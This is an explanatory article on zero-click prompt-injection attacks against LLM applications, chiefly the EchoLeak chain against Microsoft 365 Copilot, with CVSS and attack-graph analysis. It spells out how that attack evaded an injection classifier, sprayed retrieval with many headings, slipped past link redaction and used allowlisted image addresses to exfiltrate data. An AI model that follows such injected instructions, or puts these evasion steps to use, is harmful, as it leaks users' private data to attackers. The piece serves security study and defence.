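# Zero-click exploits in applications built on language models, and how chained minor flaws produce serious compromise

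## What a zero-click attack on an LLM application is

A zero-click attack on an LLM application succeeds without the victim opening, clicking or copying anything the attacker made. An LLM application is software that passes text to a large language model (LLM) and shows or acts on the model's output, such as a chatbot, mail assistant or coding assistant. The attacker writes ordinary text in a place the application may read, such as an email, a comment under an article or a paragraph in a shared document. If the application includes that text in the model's input, the model may follow it as an instruction, and private data may then leak to a server the attacker controls. Researchers have demonstrated attacks of this kind on commercial products since 2023. The attacks usually depend on a chain of several flaws, few of which would seem serious on their own.

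### A mail assistant and what it reads

Suppose an employee asks the assistant in her mail program to summarise the morning's messages. The model cannot access her mailbox, so the application collects the new messages, combines them with her request and the developer's standing instructions, and sends everything to the model as one long text. That text is the context window, which is everything the model receives for one answer. The model returns a summary and the application displays it.

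Later she asks when a supplier's contract runs out. She doesn't name a particular message, so the application first searches for documents and messages related to the question and places what it finds in the context window. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) lists the places that Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs, searches, including the user's mailbox, her stored files, her chat history and the firm's internal sites. EchoLeak is an attack on Copilot that the security firm Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, and much of the argument over the word "zero-click" concerns it.

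If she then asks the assistant to move a meeting and tell the others, the application must also give the model tools, which are functions the model can call, such as search, calendar or mail. An application that can call tools and decide its own next step is an agent.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Suppose one of the morning's messages comes from a stranger. Below a few lines about an invoice, the stranger asks the reader to find the most recent password-reset email and repeat the code. The employee would find this odd, but the model receives it in the same text as her own request and may comply.

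This is prompt injection, which is text that makes the model depart from what the developer or the user wanted. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, distinguishes between direct and indirect injection. In a direct injection, the attacker is a user of the model and types the instructions. In an indirect injection, the instructions arrive through a separate channel, such as text or images that the application pulls from a website or a database. The stranger's email is an indirect injection, and the victim is someone other than the person who wrote the prompt.

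An application can mark which text is instructions and which is data, but the marks are just more text in the same stream, and the model may ignore them. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in a blog note also titled *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, attributes the problem to the fact that "everything is concatenated together", as in a classic SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form where a name belongs, and a poorly written program pastes it into its own query. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but an LLM has no separate channel for data. The application also cannot check incoming text against a fixed format, as it could a date or a postcode, because natural language has none. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of the attack, gives this as the reason the defences against SQL injection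 do not carry over.

Email makes this problem worse because ordinary messages are full of legitimate instructions to people, such as "Please send me the figures by noon." Ravia's team wrote the EchoLeak message as a request to the human recipient and never mentioned an assistant. It passed the filter that Microsoft had trained to catch injections.

### Where the idea came from

Users were already injecting prompts directly into chatbots when *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) examined attacks in which someone other than the user supplies the prompt. The paper introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" and argued that when an application retrieves text from outside, processing that text resembles running a stranger's program.

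The attacks can be grouped by how the text reaches the model. In passive delivery, the attacker puts the instructions on a website or in a code repository, where a search may retrieve them. In active delivery, the attacker sends them, for example by email to a person whose assistant or spam filter will process it. Users may also introduce the text themselves by copying a passage from the attacker's site and pasting it into a chatbot. To hide an injection, an attacker can put the words in an image, or make the first instruction very short and have it fetch a longer one from elsewhere.

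Greshake and colleagues demonstrated attacks on Bing Chat, then Microsoft's search assistant, on code-completion tools, and on applications they had built on GPT-4. When a user had Bing Chat open beside a web page in Microsoft's browser, invisible text on the page could steer the assistant's answers. They noted that an attacker might only need to state a goal, because the model could work out the intermediate steps. They showed that the attacks could work but did not measure how often. They also raised the possibility of automated attacks with no human in the loop, in which a mail assistant reads a hostile message, looks up private data and sends it off.

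To steal data, an attacker needs a channel through which it can leave the application, and in the spring of 2023 two researchers found the same one. Chat interfaces commonly turn Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, into a formatted page that can include images. The browser loads each image by automatically sending a request to its address. If an attacker can get the model to write an image address that contains the user's data, the request carries that data to the server. *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* (Willison, 2023) reported Roman Samoilenko's version, which used a one-pixel image. The victim still had to copy text from a website that altered it, then paste the result into ChatGPT. OpenAI began to mitigate the flaw in December 2023.

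Johann Rehberger showed that an attack could work without the user pasting anything. In the test he describes in Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, he placed instructions on a web page, though a user comment or an advertisement on the page could also have carried them. A user opened the page and began to talk to Bing Chat about it. The model began following the instructions immediately but, as directed, waited two more turns before writing an image address that contained a short summary of the page and the chat, along with a secret from lower on the page. The browser then requested the image automatically, which sent the data out without a click. Rehberger reported the flaw to Microsoft on 8 April 2023, and Microsoft told him on 15 June that it had fixed it. As far as he could tell from outside, at least part of the fix was a content security policy (CSP), a rule that tells the browser from which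 addresses a page may load images. The policy allowed only a few Bing addresses. Two years later, EchoLeak got data out through an address that Copilot's own policy allowed.

### What sets the attack off

The term "zero-click" came to LLM applications from phone security, where it describes exploits that need no action by the phone's owner. Marczak, Scott-Railton and colleagues (2021), in *FORCEDENTRY*, found one such exploit on a Saudi activist's phone. The exploit, also called FORCEDENTRY, attacked Apple's image-rendering library through iMessage. An injected email, by contrast, has no effect until something places it in a context window, which may happen later or not at all.

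MITRE's *Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application* lists several events that can trigger a planted prompt: a RAG system indexes the source, a rule starts an agent, or a user runs a model on the content. The planted text may stay in place for a long time and affect more than one person. Three cases need separate treatment because they differ in how much the victim has to do.

The first is an attack with no user present. If the employee has set her assistant to sort and answer mail as it comes in, the stranger's message starts the agent when it arrives, and the attack can run while she sleeps. This type is the most similar to the phone exploit. MITRE's *Triggered* covers this case because its definition includes injections set off by an event in the victim's environment as well as by a user's action.

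In the second case, she makes an unrelated routine request, such as asking for her morning summary or about holiday rules, and the application retrieves the stranger's message along with the rest. She has not opened the message and may not know that it exists. EchoLeak worked this way, and Reddy and Gujral's description of the attack includes the condition that the victim "will at least occasionally invoke Copilot" in the course of normal work.

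The third case needs one click, on a link or file that the attacker supplied. In an early version of EchoLeak, Copilot's answer contained a link with the stolen data in its address, and the data left the firm only if the user clicked. The researchers then replaced the link with an image, which the browser loads automatically. One-click attacks need not involve prompt injection. In a review of a year of work by its red team (staff who attack the firm's own products to find weaknesses), Microsoft (2026) mentions a one-click flaw in OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, that let an attacker run code remotely by hijacking a network connection.

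Rehberger's attack on Bing Chat falls between these. The user did not have to click on anything hostile, but had opened the page that contained the instructions and started a conversation beside it.

### The dispute over "zero-click" and "first"

Ravia announced EchoLeak as the first known zero-click AI vulnerability, and the press repeated the claim. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* opens with "In a world first". Critics have disputed both that EchoLeak was the first and that it was a zero-click AI vulnerability.

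The attack is "zero-click" in the sense that, as Ravia puts it, it needs no *specific* user interaction. It still works only if the employee uses Copilot and asks a question for which the search returns the attacker's email. Ravia's team improved the odds of this by covering many likely topics in a single message, but the attacker still does not control when the attack happens, or whether it happens at all.

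Still, the victim never touches the attacker's message. Most advice to users about hostile mail concerns what they do with it, such as leaving attachments unopened and checking the address before clicking, and none of that would help here. Ravia adds that, to his team's knowledge, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack either. This seems a good enough reason to keep the label "zero-click", provided it means that the victim takes no action directed at the attacker's content. The attack still depends on her using the assistant, so an organisation that wants to know its exposure has to ask how much its staff use it, which was not a factor with FORCEDENTRY.

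The claim that EchoLeak was "first" is harder to defend. Field Effect, a security company, judged that the technique comes down to prompt injection, which others had already demonstrated, though in forms that required explicit user engagement or had limited reach. Willison went further and called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks seen in a dozen products. He had been keeping a list, and in *GitHub Copilot Chat* he names ChatGPT, Google Bard, Writer.com, Amazon Q and Google NotebookLM as earlier examples of data theft through Markdown images. He also saw no need for Ravia's new term, "LLM scope violation", which describes an outsider's instructions making the model draw on trusted data elsewhere in the context window.

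Ravia responded to the criticism that EchoLeak was familiar by arguing that, in earlier attacks, either the user had to point the chatbot at a malicious resource or the attacker could extract only very restricted data. The Bing Chat case partly supports him. In Rehberger's attack, the user brought the page to the assistant, and the attack exposed that page and the conversation. EchoLeak's email arrived uninvited and could expose whatever Copilot had retrieved from the firm's files. But a reader who opens a respectable site with a hostile comment on it has hardly chosen a malicious resource, so the two cases differ less than the announcement implies. The Bing Chat case also contradicts Ravia's broader claim that EchoLeak was the first practical attack on an LLM application that adversaries could weaponise, since Microsoft had acknowledged and fixed that practical attack in 2023.

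Reddy and Gujral support the claim that EchoLeak was novel by arguing that prompt injection had until then been largely theoretical, with no confirmed real-world breach. EchoLeak was not a confirmed breach either, since Microsoft stated that no customer had been affected. Aim Security sold protection for AI applications, and Ravia's report ends by recommending the firm's guardrails against scope violations. However, the flaw itself is not in doubt, because Microsoft confirmed and fixed it.

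### How the standard scores treat a click

A flaw confirmed by its vendor commonly receives a CVE, a public identifier with a year and a serial number. EchoLeak is CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft's June 2025 advisory described it as "AI command injection" and rated it critical, as SecurityWeek's *'EchoLeak' AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reported. Because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, customers had no patch to install.

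A CVE record usually carries a score under CVSS, a standard that rates severity from 0 to 10. The non-profit FIRST owns the standard, according to NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. A formula calculates the score from the answers to short questions, such as whether the attacker can work over a network, whether they need an account, and how much data is at stake. In version 3.1, scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are High and scores of 9.0 or more are Critical.

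CERT/CC's *User Interaction* describes the two schemes in use for classifying the user interaction an exploit needs. The older one has the values "None" and "Required", where Required means that a user must take some action before the flaw can be exploited. The newer one, from CVSS 4.0, splits Required into "Active" and "Passive". Active means that the user performs specific, conscious interactions with the attacker's payload, or overrides a protection. Passive means limited interaction that the user would consider involuntary. As a practical test, Finite State's *All you need is exploit maturity* counts an interaction as Passive if a savvy user could not have spotted and avoided it, as with an exploit that runs when somebody logs in.

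Here is how the definitions apply to the three cases, along with the severity Microsoft assigns to prompt injections that steal another user's data or act on that user's behalf.

| What sets the attack off | CVSS 3.1 | CVSS 4.0 | Microsoft's severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event, with no user present | None | None | Critical |
| An unrelated routine request | Required, read literally; Microsoft entered None for EchoLeak | Passive fits best | Critical, as for EchoLeak |
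| One click on the attacker's link or file | Required | Active, in most cases | Important |

The middle row raises the same dispute. Asking Copilot a question is "some action", so a literal reader of version 3.1 would have marked EchoLeak as Required. Microsoft marked it None, and Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows the resulting score of 9.3. Recalculating with Required lowers the score to 8.2, from Critical to High. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* lists a second score for the same flaw, 7.5, which also uses None for user interaction but assumes less damage. Version 4.0's Passive value describes the case better than None or Required, but neither published score uses that version.

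A flaw that requires a click can still have a high severity score. Intruder also lists a Copilot flaw in which the application could redirect a user to an untrusted site. Its record lists user interaction as Required, which lowers the part of the score that measures ease of attack to 2.8, compared with 3.9 in the assessment that gave EchoLeak a total of 7.5. The Copilot flaw's total is still 9.3 because the damage after the click was greater.

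## Why weak flaws add up to a serious one

EchoLeak worked only because four things happened: Copilot retrieved a stranger's email, Microsoft's filter failed to block it, the model followed its instructions, and the browser loaded an image from an address that the policy allowed. Only the filter's failure looks like a clear defect. Search is supposed to find relevant mail, and browsers are supposed to load images. Security researchers knew about this kind of problem long before LLM applications existed.

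### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells what he calls a nearly true story about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s. Customers could run the compiler, a program that translates source code into something the machine can execute, and give it the name of a file to receive debugging output. To collect statistics on how people used the programming language, Tymshare's engineers gave the compiler permission to write in its own directory, which held both the statistics file and the billing file. One customer learned the billing file's name and gave it as the destination for his debugging output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

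The compiler had permission to write to that file, but the customer did not. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who started it and the permission attached to it, and could not specify which it was using for a given write.

Hardy's answer to the question of blame matters most for chained flaws. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct at first. It became wrong when somebody later gave the compiler an extra permission for a sensible purpose. A reviewer who looked at only the output code, or only the permission, would have found nothing to report.

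Tymshare first added a system call that let the compiler switch between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and authorise the holder to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for his own output file, but he could not direct it to the billing file because he held no capability for that file.

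A mail assistant is in much the same position as the compiler. It can read the employee's mailbox on her authority, while a stranger can only send her mail. But the stranger's text reaches the model, which can use her authority. *Silent Egress* (2026), which examines agents that leak data after reading a web page, distinguishes this from the older cases, where it was unclear whom the deputy served. With an agent, it is unclear what the user meant, because the model cannot reliably tell her request to fetch a page from an instruction inside that page. The paper also compares the attack to server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker makes a trusted server fetch an address of his choosing. An ordinary SSRF attacker has to control the parameters of the request, but an agent's model composes the request from a sentence he writes, so he doesn't need to know the format that any particular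 tool expects.

Authority may also pass through several agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a case where a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in her inbox, and one message contains text that asks for a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, but omits the restriction that the task was only to read. The second agent calls the payment tool with a valid credential. The payment service verifies the caller as designed and sends the money, but it has no way to detect that a line in an email caused the call.

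Writers use the term differently. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) reserves "confused deputy" for cases where an authenticated user borrows the agent's higher permissions, such as when an employee asks for everyone's salaries and gets them because the agent, unlike her, may read the personnel database. That is closer to the case of Hardy's customer, who was also a legitimate user of the machine. This narrower sense would exclude EchoLeak, because Copilot searches with its user's permissions and so read nothing that the victim could not have read herself. The wider sense is more useful for zero-click attacks, because the attacker usually has no account on the system.

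### Three ordinary features

The confused deputy explains how an outsider can use someone else's authority, but stealing data also requires data worth taking and a way to send it out. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three conditions that together make data theft possible. The agent has access to private data. It is exposed to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker can control. And it can communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out.

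People install assistants to get these features. Willison notes that access to private data is one of the most common reasons for giving a model tools. A mail assistant that never read mail from strangers would miss most of what an office receives, and one that could neither send replies nor show pictures would not be very useful.

Removing any one of the three conditions (access to private data, exposure to outsiders' text, and a way to send data out) changes the outcome. Suppose an assistant searches the firm's files and reads documents from suppliers but cannot send data out. A hostile supplier might make it give the employee a false answer, which is a real harm, but could not obtain the files. An assistant that reads only what the employee wrote can safely send mail, because an outsider has no way to give it instructions. An assistant that browses the open web and can contact any address,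 but holds no private data, can leak little beyond the conversation itself.

Email alone nearly meets all three conditions. The mailbox is private, anyone who knows the address can write to it, and a tool that reads mail can often send it. Willison's example of a single tool with all three features is GitHub's official server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to models. The server could read public issues, which are reports that any stranger can file, read private code repositories, and open pull requests, which are proposed changes that outsiders may be able to see. In other cases, the user creates the combination by adding a second tool. Each tool's maker may have reviewed it, but nobody has reviewed the two together. The problem with Tymshare's compiler also came from an addition made elsewhere.

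Willison lists seventeen systems in which researchers found this kind of theft between April 2023 and June 2025. He reports that the vendors fixed nearly all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. The model was still as likely to follow a stranger's instructions, but it could no longer send anything out. No one can apply this fix when users combine tools themselves, because private data may come in through one company's tool and leave through another's.

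The three conditions describe only data theft. An agent that can delete files or run code can do damage without any way to send data out, which is why Meta's later "Rule of Two" counts changes to a system alongside outside communication. Willison's statement that an attacker can "easily" exploit an agent with all three features also needs some qualification, because Ravia's team had to get past a trained filter and a content security policy before EchoLeak worked. The conditions show where theft is possible but not how often it succeeds.

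### Why the flaw in the middle may be permanent

An agent could safely have all three features if its model reliably ignored instructions from strangers. Programmers solved SQL injection, but David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 blog post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), that comparing the two problems misleads people, including experienced web developers.

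He grants that the two look alike, since in both a system treats data as an instruction, but they differ in what an engineer can do about it. A database engine executes instructions and stores or uses data, so instructions and data differ in kind and an engineer can enforce the difference. Sending them separately is therefore a complete fix, because no input can then become a command.

An LLM has no such place to intervene. It receives a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Developers can try to detect injections, train the model to prioritize its instructions, or mark which passages are data. David C argues that these methods all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not contain one. He concludes that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

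David C would have developers treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A programmer can repair a compiler like Hardy's, but nobody can promise the same for a model, so the designer should assume that an attacker will sometimes succeed and ask what the attacker could then do. In the worst case, the attacker could do anything that direct access to the tools would allow. The most important protections are therefore deterministic: ordinary program code outside the model that limits what the system can do, regardless of what the model writes. David C also commends a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests, it may not be a good use for an LLM.

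The fact that a model processes only tokens convincingly explains why nobody can promise that it will always keep instructions and data apart. It does not establish how rarely a well-trained model might confuse them, and David C hedges accordingly, with "may" and "a good chance". Still, a failure rate that would be acceptable in a spelling checker can be far too high here, because an attacker can try again. Willison makes this complaint about security products that advertise detecting 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security. Whether the other 5% are enough for an attacker depends on the remaining steps of the chain and the number of attempts the attacker can make.

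### Attack graphs

Security engineers met this problem earlier in office networks, where an intruder moves from one machine to the next. In *Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs*, a report for the US standards institute NIST, Singhal and Ou (2011) warned that judging a network's security requires knowing how its vulnerabilities combine, not just how many there are. An attack graph is a diagram of these combinations. Its nodes are the attacker's actions and the positions gained through them, and its arrows show which nodes make others possible.

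Where arrows meet at a node, the attacker needs everything that leads into it if it is an AND node, but only one of the alternatives if it is an OR node. *Efficient Attack Graph Analysis through Approximate Inference* (2016) says that at an AND node, the attacker must have compromised all the parent nodes before attempting the next action, and that the attempt may still fail.

The arithmetic follows from this. *FASHION* (2019), a paper on securing virtual networks, takes it from earlier work by Wang and colleagues. Each action has a component score p, which is its chance of success once everything it requires is in place. The chance that the attacker gets all the way through the action is

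P = p × P₁ × P₂ × …

where P₁, P₂ and so on are the chances that he has met each requirement. For two alternatives with chances a and b, the chance that at least one works is

P = a + b − ab

The last term is there because adding a and b counts twice the occasions on which both would have worked.

These formulas have two weak points. First, they assume that the chances are independent, which *FASHION* acknowledges may not be true in a real graph, since paths overlap. Researchers often make this assumption because the problem is much harder without it. Second, many papers derive the chances from CVSS scores. *Efficient Attack Graph Analysis through Approximate Inference* points out that a CVSS score measures how severe a flaw is, not how often an attack on it succeeds. The paper considers the exploitability part of the score, which rates how hard a flaw is to exploit, a better stand-in.

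*ATAG* (2025) extended the method to AI agents by adding rules for applications built on agents to MulVAL, an open-source tool that generates attack graphs from logical rules. In MulVAL, a rule's conclusion holds if all of its conditions hold, which gives an AND node. Two rules with the same conclusion give an OR node.

Willison's three conditions form a small attack graph. Private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out meet at an AND node, since the attack needs all three. The way to send data out is an OR node, because an image, a hyperlink or an outgoing message would each be enough.

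### An illustrative calculation

The following figures are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. An attacker sends a message to one employee at each of 100 firms that all use the same mail assistant. Each probability in the table assumes that the steps above it succeeded.

| Step | Probability | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The application retrieves the message | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| The filter misses it | 0.2 | 0.06 |
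| The model obeys it | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| The exit route works | 0.9 | 0.027 |

At any one firm, the attack fails more than 97% of the time. A security team that tried it once on its own assistant would probably see nothing happen and might well move on to something else.

An attacker, however, can email a hundred firms with hardly more effort than one. If the attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is 0.973¹⁰⁰, or about 6%. The attacker therefore has about a 94% chance of at least one success, and on average gets into 2.7 firms. It is fair to assume that this kind of attack is easy to repeat, since the US cybersecurity agency CISA marked EchoLeak as a flaw that attackers could automate, according to the record reproduced by the vulnerability database GCVE (2025).

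If every firm used a better filter that misses only 5% of attacks, like the products Willison distrusts, the attacker's chance of success per target would fall to just under 0.7%. He would still have a 49% chance of at least one success over 100 targets, and would almost certainly have one over 1,000. The better filter is useful because it cuts his average number of successes to a quarter of what it was, but it does not make any firm safe.

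### When the steps are not independent

The 94% figure assumes that whether the message gets through at one firm is independent of whether it gets through at the others, which is wrong for most commercial assistants. All 100 firms use the same product with the same filter, so if the attacker sends one fixed message, it may well get through at every firm or at none.

In that case there is an 80% chance that the filter stops the whole campaign. In the other 20% the filter stops nothing, and the chance of success per target is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.135, which makes at least one success in 100 targets practically certain. The attacker's overall chance is therefore about 20%, far below 94%.

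The average number of firms robbed per campaign is still 2.7, but most campaigns now achieve nothing, while one in five gets into 13 or 14 firms at once. Each customer faces the same risk as before, but the vendor now faces an occasional disaster instead of small, scattered losses.

A careful attacker can also take out his own subscription, send drafts to his own mailbox, and rewrite the message until it passes the filter. The chance of passing the filter then rises from 0.2 to 1, each target has a 13.5% chance of being compromised, and the probability that all 100 escape is below one in a million. This assumes that his copy of the product filters mail as the victims' copies do, which is likely when one vendor runs the service for everybody. David C expects that attackers will have to refine their attacks, and he advises developers to log failed tool calls to catch them doing so. That helps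 when the attacker practises on the victim's system, but only the vendor has a chance of noticing practice on the attacker's own account.

The exit route is also a shared step, since a policy that allows an address for one customer probably allows it for all. Retrieval is the closest to independent, because it depends on what each employee happens to ask. Whether the model follows the attacker's instructions is partly shared. The same message can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, but wording that often works on a model at one firm will tend to work on the same model at another.

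A second exit route adds little at first. Suppose it also works with probability 0.9, independently of the first. By the OR formula, at least one of the two works with probability 0.99. The chance of success per target rises from 0.027 to 0.0297, and the chance of at least one success among 100 independent targets rises from 94% to 95%. The second route matters once the vendor finds and closes the first. The chance per target then falls only to 0.027, the same as when the attacker had one route, so the repair does almost nothing to protect customers.

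If the vendor closes every exit route, the last factor is zero and so is the product, no matter how many targets the attacker tries or how much they practise against the filter. Closing the exits therefore appeals to vendors more than teaching the model to be suspicious, because a rule about addresses can be absolute, unlike a model's judgement. But finding every route is hard. Willison calls the ways a tool might send data out "almost limitless", and EchoLeak's image went through an address that Microsoft itself had put on the allowlist. Closing the exits also doesn't prevent false answers or harmful actions inside the system.

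### How severity scores treat a chain

The CVSS scores that vendors publish were made for individual vulnerabilities, according to FIRST's *User Guide* (2019) for version 3.1. The guide also discusses vulnerability chaining, but states that this is "not a formal metric" and offers it as guidance to analysts. An analyst who scores a chain should list each vulnerability with its own score, alongside a score for the whole chain. The chain's score combines the exploitability values of the flaw that is easiest to reach with the impact values of the flaw that does the most damage.

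The guide works through an example with two flaws. It gives the answers to the scoring questions but no totals, so the totals below come from putting those answers into the version 3.1 formula.

| Flaw | What the attacker needs | Damage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A low-privileged account on the machine | High | 7.8 |
| B | Network access, and some action by a user | Low | 6.3 |
| B, then A | Network access, and some action by a user | High | 8.8 |

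Flaw B gives a remote attacker a foothold on the machine, which meets the conditions for exploiting flaw A. The combined score is rightly higher than the score for either flaw alone. But the method doesn't multiply probabilities, so a chain that works one time in forty gets the same score as one that works every time. It also requires each step to be a vulnerability that somebody has scored, and some of the steps in an attack such as EchoLeak are features. A search that retrieves relevant email has no CVE, so an analyst following the guide would have nothing to list for it.

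Another rule in the guide helps explain why steps look minor when a triage team, the people who sort incoming reports, assesses them separately. Analysts should count only damage they are confident the attacker can achieve. Suppose a web server discloses the administrator's password to anyone who sends it a certain request. Under the guide, this flaw scores 7.5, for loss of confidentiality alone, because the analyst does not know whether the attacker can use the password anywhere. If a user already logged in to the machine obtains the same password, the analyst knows the attacker can use it, and the score is 7.8, although fewer people could carry out the attack.

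Under this rule, a chat window that loads images from any address scores 0.0. The formula gives that score to any flaw without impact, and this one discloses nothing by itself because something else must first put private data into the address. Much the same is true of a filter that misses one odd message, if the only result is that a model receives some text. A team that gets these as two reports in different months can reasonably close both. Each decision is correct for the individual flaw, but the attack graph shows that closing the image route would have reduced the whole chain to zero, and neither score includes that benefit.

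Testers of conventional systems have run into the same gap. LevelBlue's *CVSS for Penetration Test Results Part II Attack Sequences*, a post by a security company, suggested adding a measure called "Coexistent Vulnerability" to the part of CVSS that an organisation adjusts for its own circumstances. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) again covers chaining in its assessment advice.

Microsoft gave the whole EchoLeak chain a single CVE. The public description is one sentence about command injection, and the record lists one type of weakness, so readers would not learn from it that the attack also needed an exit route. The record also includes both scores mentioned earlier. GCVE attributes the 9.3 to Microsoft and the 7.5 to NIST, which runs the US national database. The change history on CVEFeed, a site that tracks such records, dates Microsoft's assessment to 11 June 2025 and NIST's to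 10 July. Some vulnerability listings show only the 9.3, which readers can easily mistake for the government's figure.

The two assessments differ on only two answers. Microsoft entered a low loss of integrity, meaning that the attacker could alter something, while NIST entered none. Microsoft also marked the scope as changed, which in CVSS means that a flaw in one component harms resources under a different security authority. NIST marked it as unchanged. Switching only the integrity answer to Microsoft's raises NIST's score from 7.5 to 8.2, and switching only the scope answer raises it to 8.6. Switching both raises the score above 9.0, which makes the rating Critical.

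The record gives no reasons for either choice, but disagreement over scope is to be expected when a single score covers a whole chain. An analyst who treats Copilot as one product sees a disclosure within it, while one who follows the data from the mailbox and the firm's files out through the browser sees several systems and could argue for "changed". Microsoft's score was the higher of the two, so the difference is not evidence that it downplayed the flaw.

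Such comparisons will become rarer. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (April 2026) reports NIST's announcement that it will no longer routinely add its own severity score when the organisation that submitted the CVE has already given one. Users can still request a separate score by email, but the vendor's score will often be the only one published for a flaw in a hosted assistant.

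## Microsoft 365 Copilot: EchoLeak and the chains that followed

Between June 2025 and December 2026, security researchers disclosed four attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, named EchoLeak, SearchLeak, ChatMate and ReLeak. The researchers all work for companies that sell security products, but Microsoft fixed the flaws in every case, so the flaws themselves are not in doubt. Because all four attacks targeted the same product, comparing them shows which techniques a fix blocked and which still worked.

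### EchoLeak: reaching the model

In Reddy and Gujral's threat model for EchoLeak, the attacker can only email an employee who uses Copilot. He has no account in the victim's organisation and cannot query Copilot himself. Copilot could not send email on its own at the time, so any stolen data had to leave through the text of an answer.

The attacker's message first had to pass a classifier that Microsoft had trained to recognise injections and stop them before they reached Copilot's main model. Microsoft calls such attacks XPIA, for cross-prompt injection attack. According to Reddy and Gujral, the classifier would have blocked an email that openly told Copilot to ignore its previous instructions. The EchoLeak email, which read like a request to the human recipient, got through. Ravia blames a shortage of training data, since good collections of real injections are scarce and an injection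 can take any topic, tone or language. The attack depended on getting past the classifier, because otherwise the main model would never have received the attacker's text.

An email that passed the classifier entered the context window only if Copilot retrieved it to answer a question, which the attacker could neither see nor choose. Ravia's team therefore made one email match many questions, a technique he calls "RAG spraying".

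He explains it on the assumption, which he could not confirm, that Copilot searches by meaning. In a search of this kind, a separate model called an embedder turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers that marks a point in space. It does the same with the user's question, and the application fetches the passages that lie closest. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

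Here a and b are the two vectors. The value is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. A short email occupies one point, so only questions near that point retrieve it. An attacker can cover more of the space by sending many emails or, as Ravia's team did, by sending one very long email that the search system cuts into chunks, each with its own point.

The team also considered spreading the chunks out by garbling their text, for example by adding stray characters or replacing an s with a 5. Such changes should hardly affect what a large language model understands, but they can move a passage a long way in the embedder's space. In a test on an OpenAI embedder, text-embedding-ada-002, the similarity between a passage and its garbled copy fell as low as 0.7, which was lower than the similarity between the phrases "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring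 philosophy of science". But the team did not know which embedder Copilot used, and garbling that scatters the chunks for one embedder may not scatter them for another.

So they took a cruder approach and repeated the email's instructions under a series of headings, each presented as a complete guide to some office matter, such as onboarding new staff or taking leave of absence. This was enough for Copilot to retrieve the email when a user asked about various topics. However, Ravia gives no retrieval rate, and SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* points out that the victim in Aim Security's demonstration video asks about a subject the email mentions. Without the varied headings, the attack would still have been possible, but only if a user asked one particular question that most employees might never ask.

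### What the email asked for

The email contained an instruction for the model to find the most sensitive information in its context window and write it into a web address. Ravia considers this the core of the attack and calls it an "LLM scope violation". The attacker did not need to know what the firm's files contained, because the model made the selection. It could draw on the whole conversation, anything Copilot had retrieved, and details that Microsoft loads into every conversation, such as the names of the user and her organisation. Without the instruction in the email, the attacker could have influenced Copilot's answers to the employee but would have learnt nothing himself.

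Ravia compares the model to a suid program on a Unix system, which runs with its owner's permissions no matter who starts it. This is the confused deputy problem again, but Ravia argues that a narrower name for this type of injection might lead to an equally specific defence. In Ravia's example from older software, "buffer overflow" covers a broad family of memory errors, and the narrower term "stack overflow" helped programmers develop stack canaries, which are known values that a program places in memory and later checks for damage.

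The comparison holds only in part. A program can check a canary exactly, because the value has either changed or not. An assistant could also keep an exact record of which passages came from outside the firm. But when a genuine customer writes to ask for last month's figures, the employee wants the assistant to look at internal data to help with the reply. A guard against scope violations must therefore judge from the meaning of the text which uses of internal data the employee would accept, and the classifier had just failed at a judgement of that kind.

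### EchoLeak: getting the data out

The model would now write the firm's secrets into a web address, but Microsoft had put two more protections between that address and the attacker's server.

One defence was link redaction, which removed external hyperlinks from Copilot's answers before the user could click on them. The filter recognised the usual Markdown form, in which the address comes directly after the link text, but missed reference-style links, in which a short label follows the text and the address appears on a separate line. Bypassing the classifier and the redaction gave the attacker only the early, one-click version of the attack, which still required the user to click the link.

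The same notation works for images, which should have removed the need for a click, but the other protection, Copilot's content security policy, stopped the browser from loading images from the attacker's server. The attacker therefore also needed an address on the policy's allowlist that would forward the request to that server.

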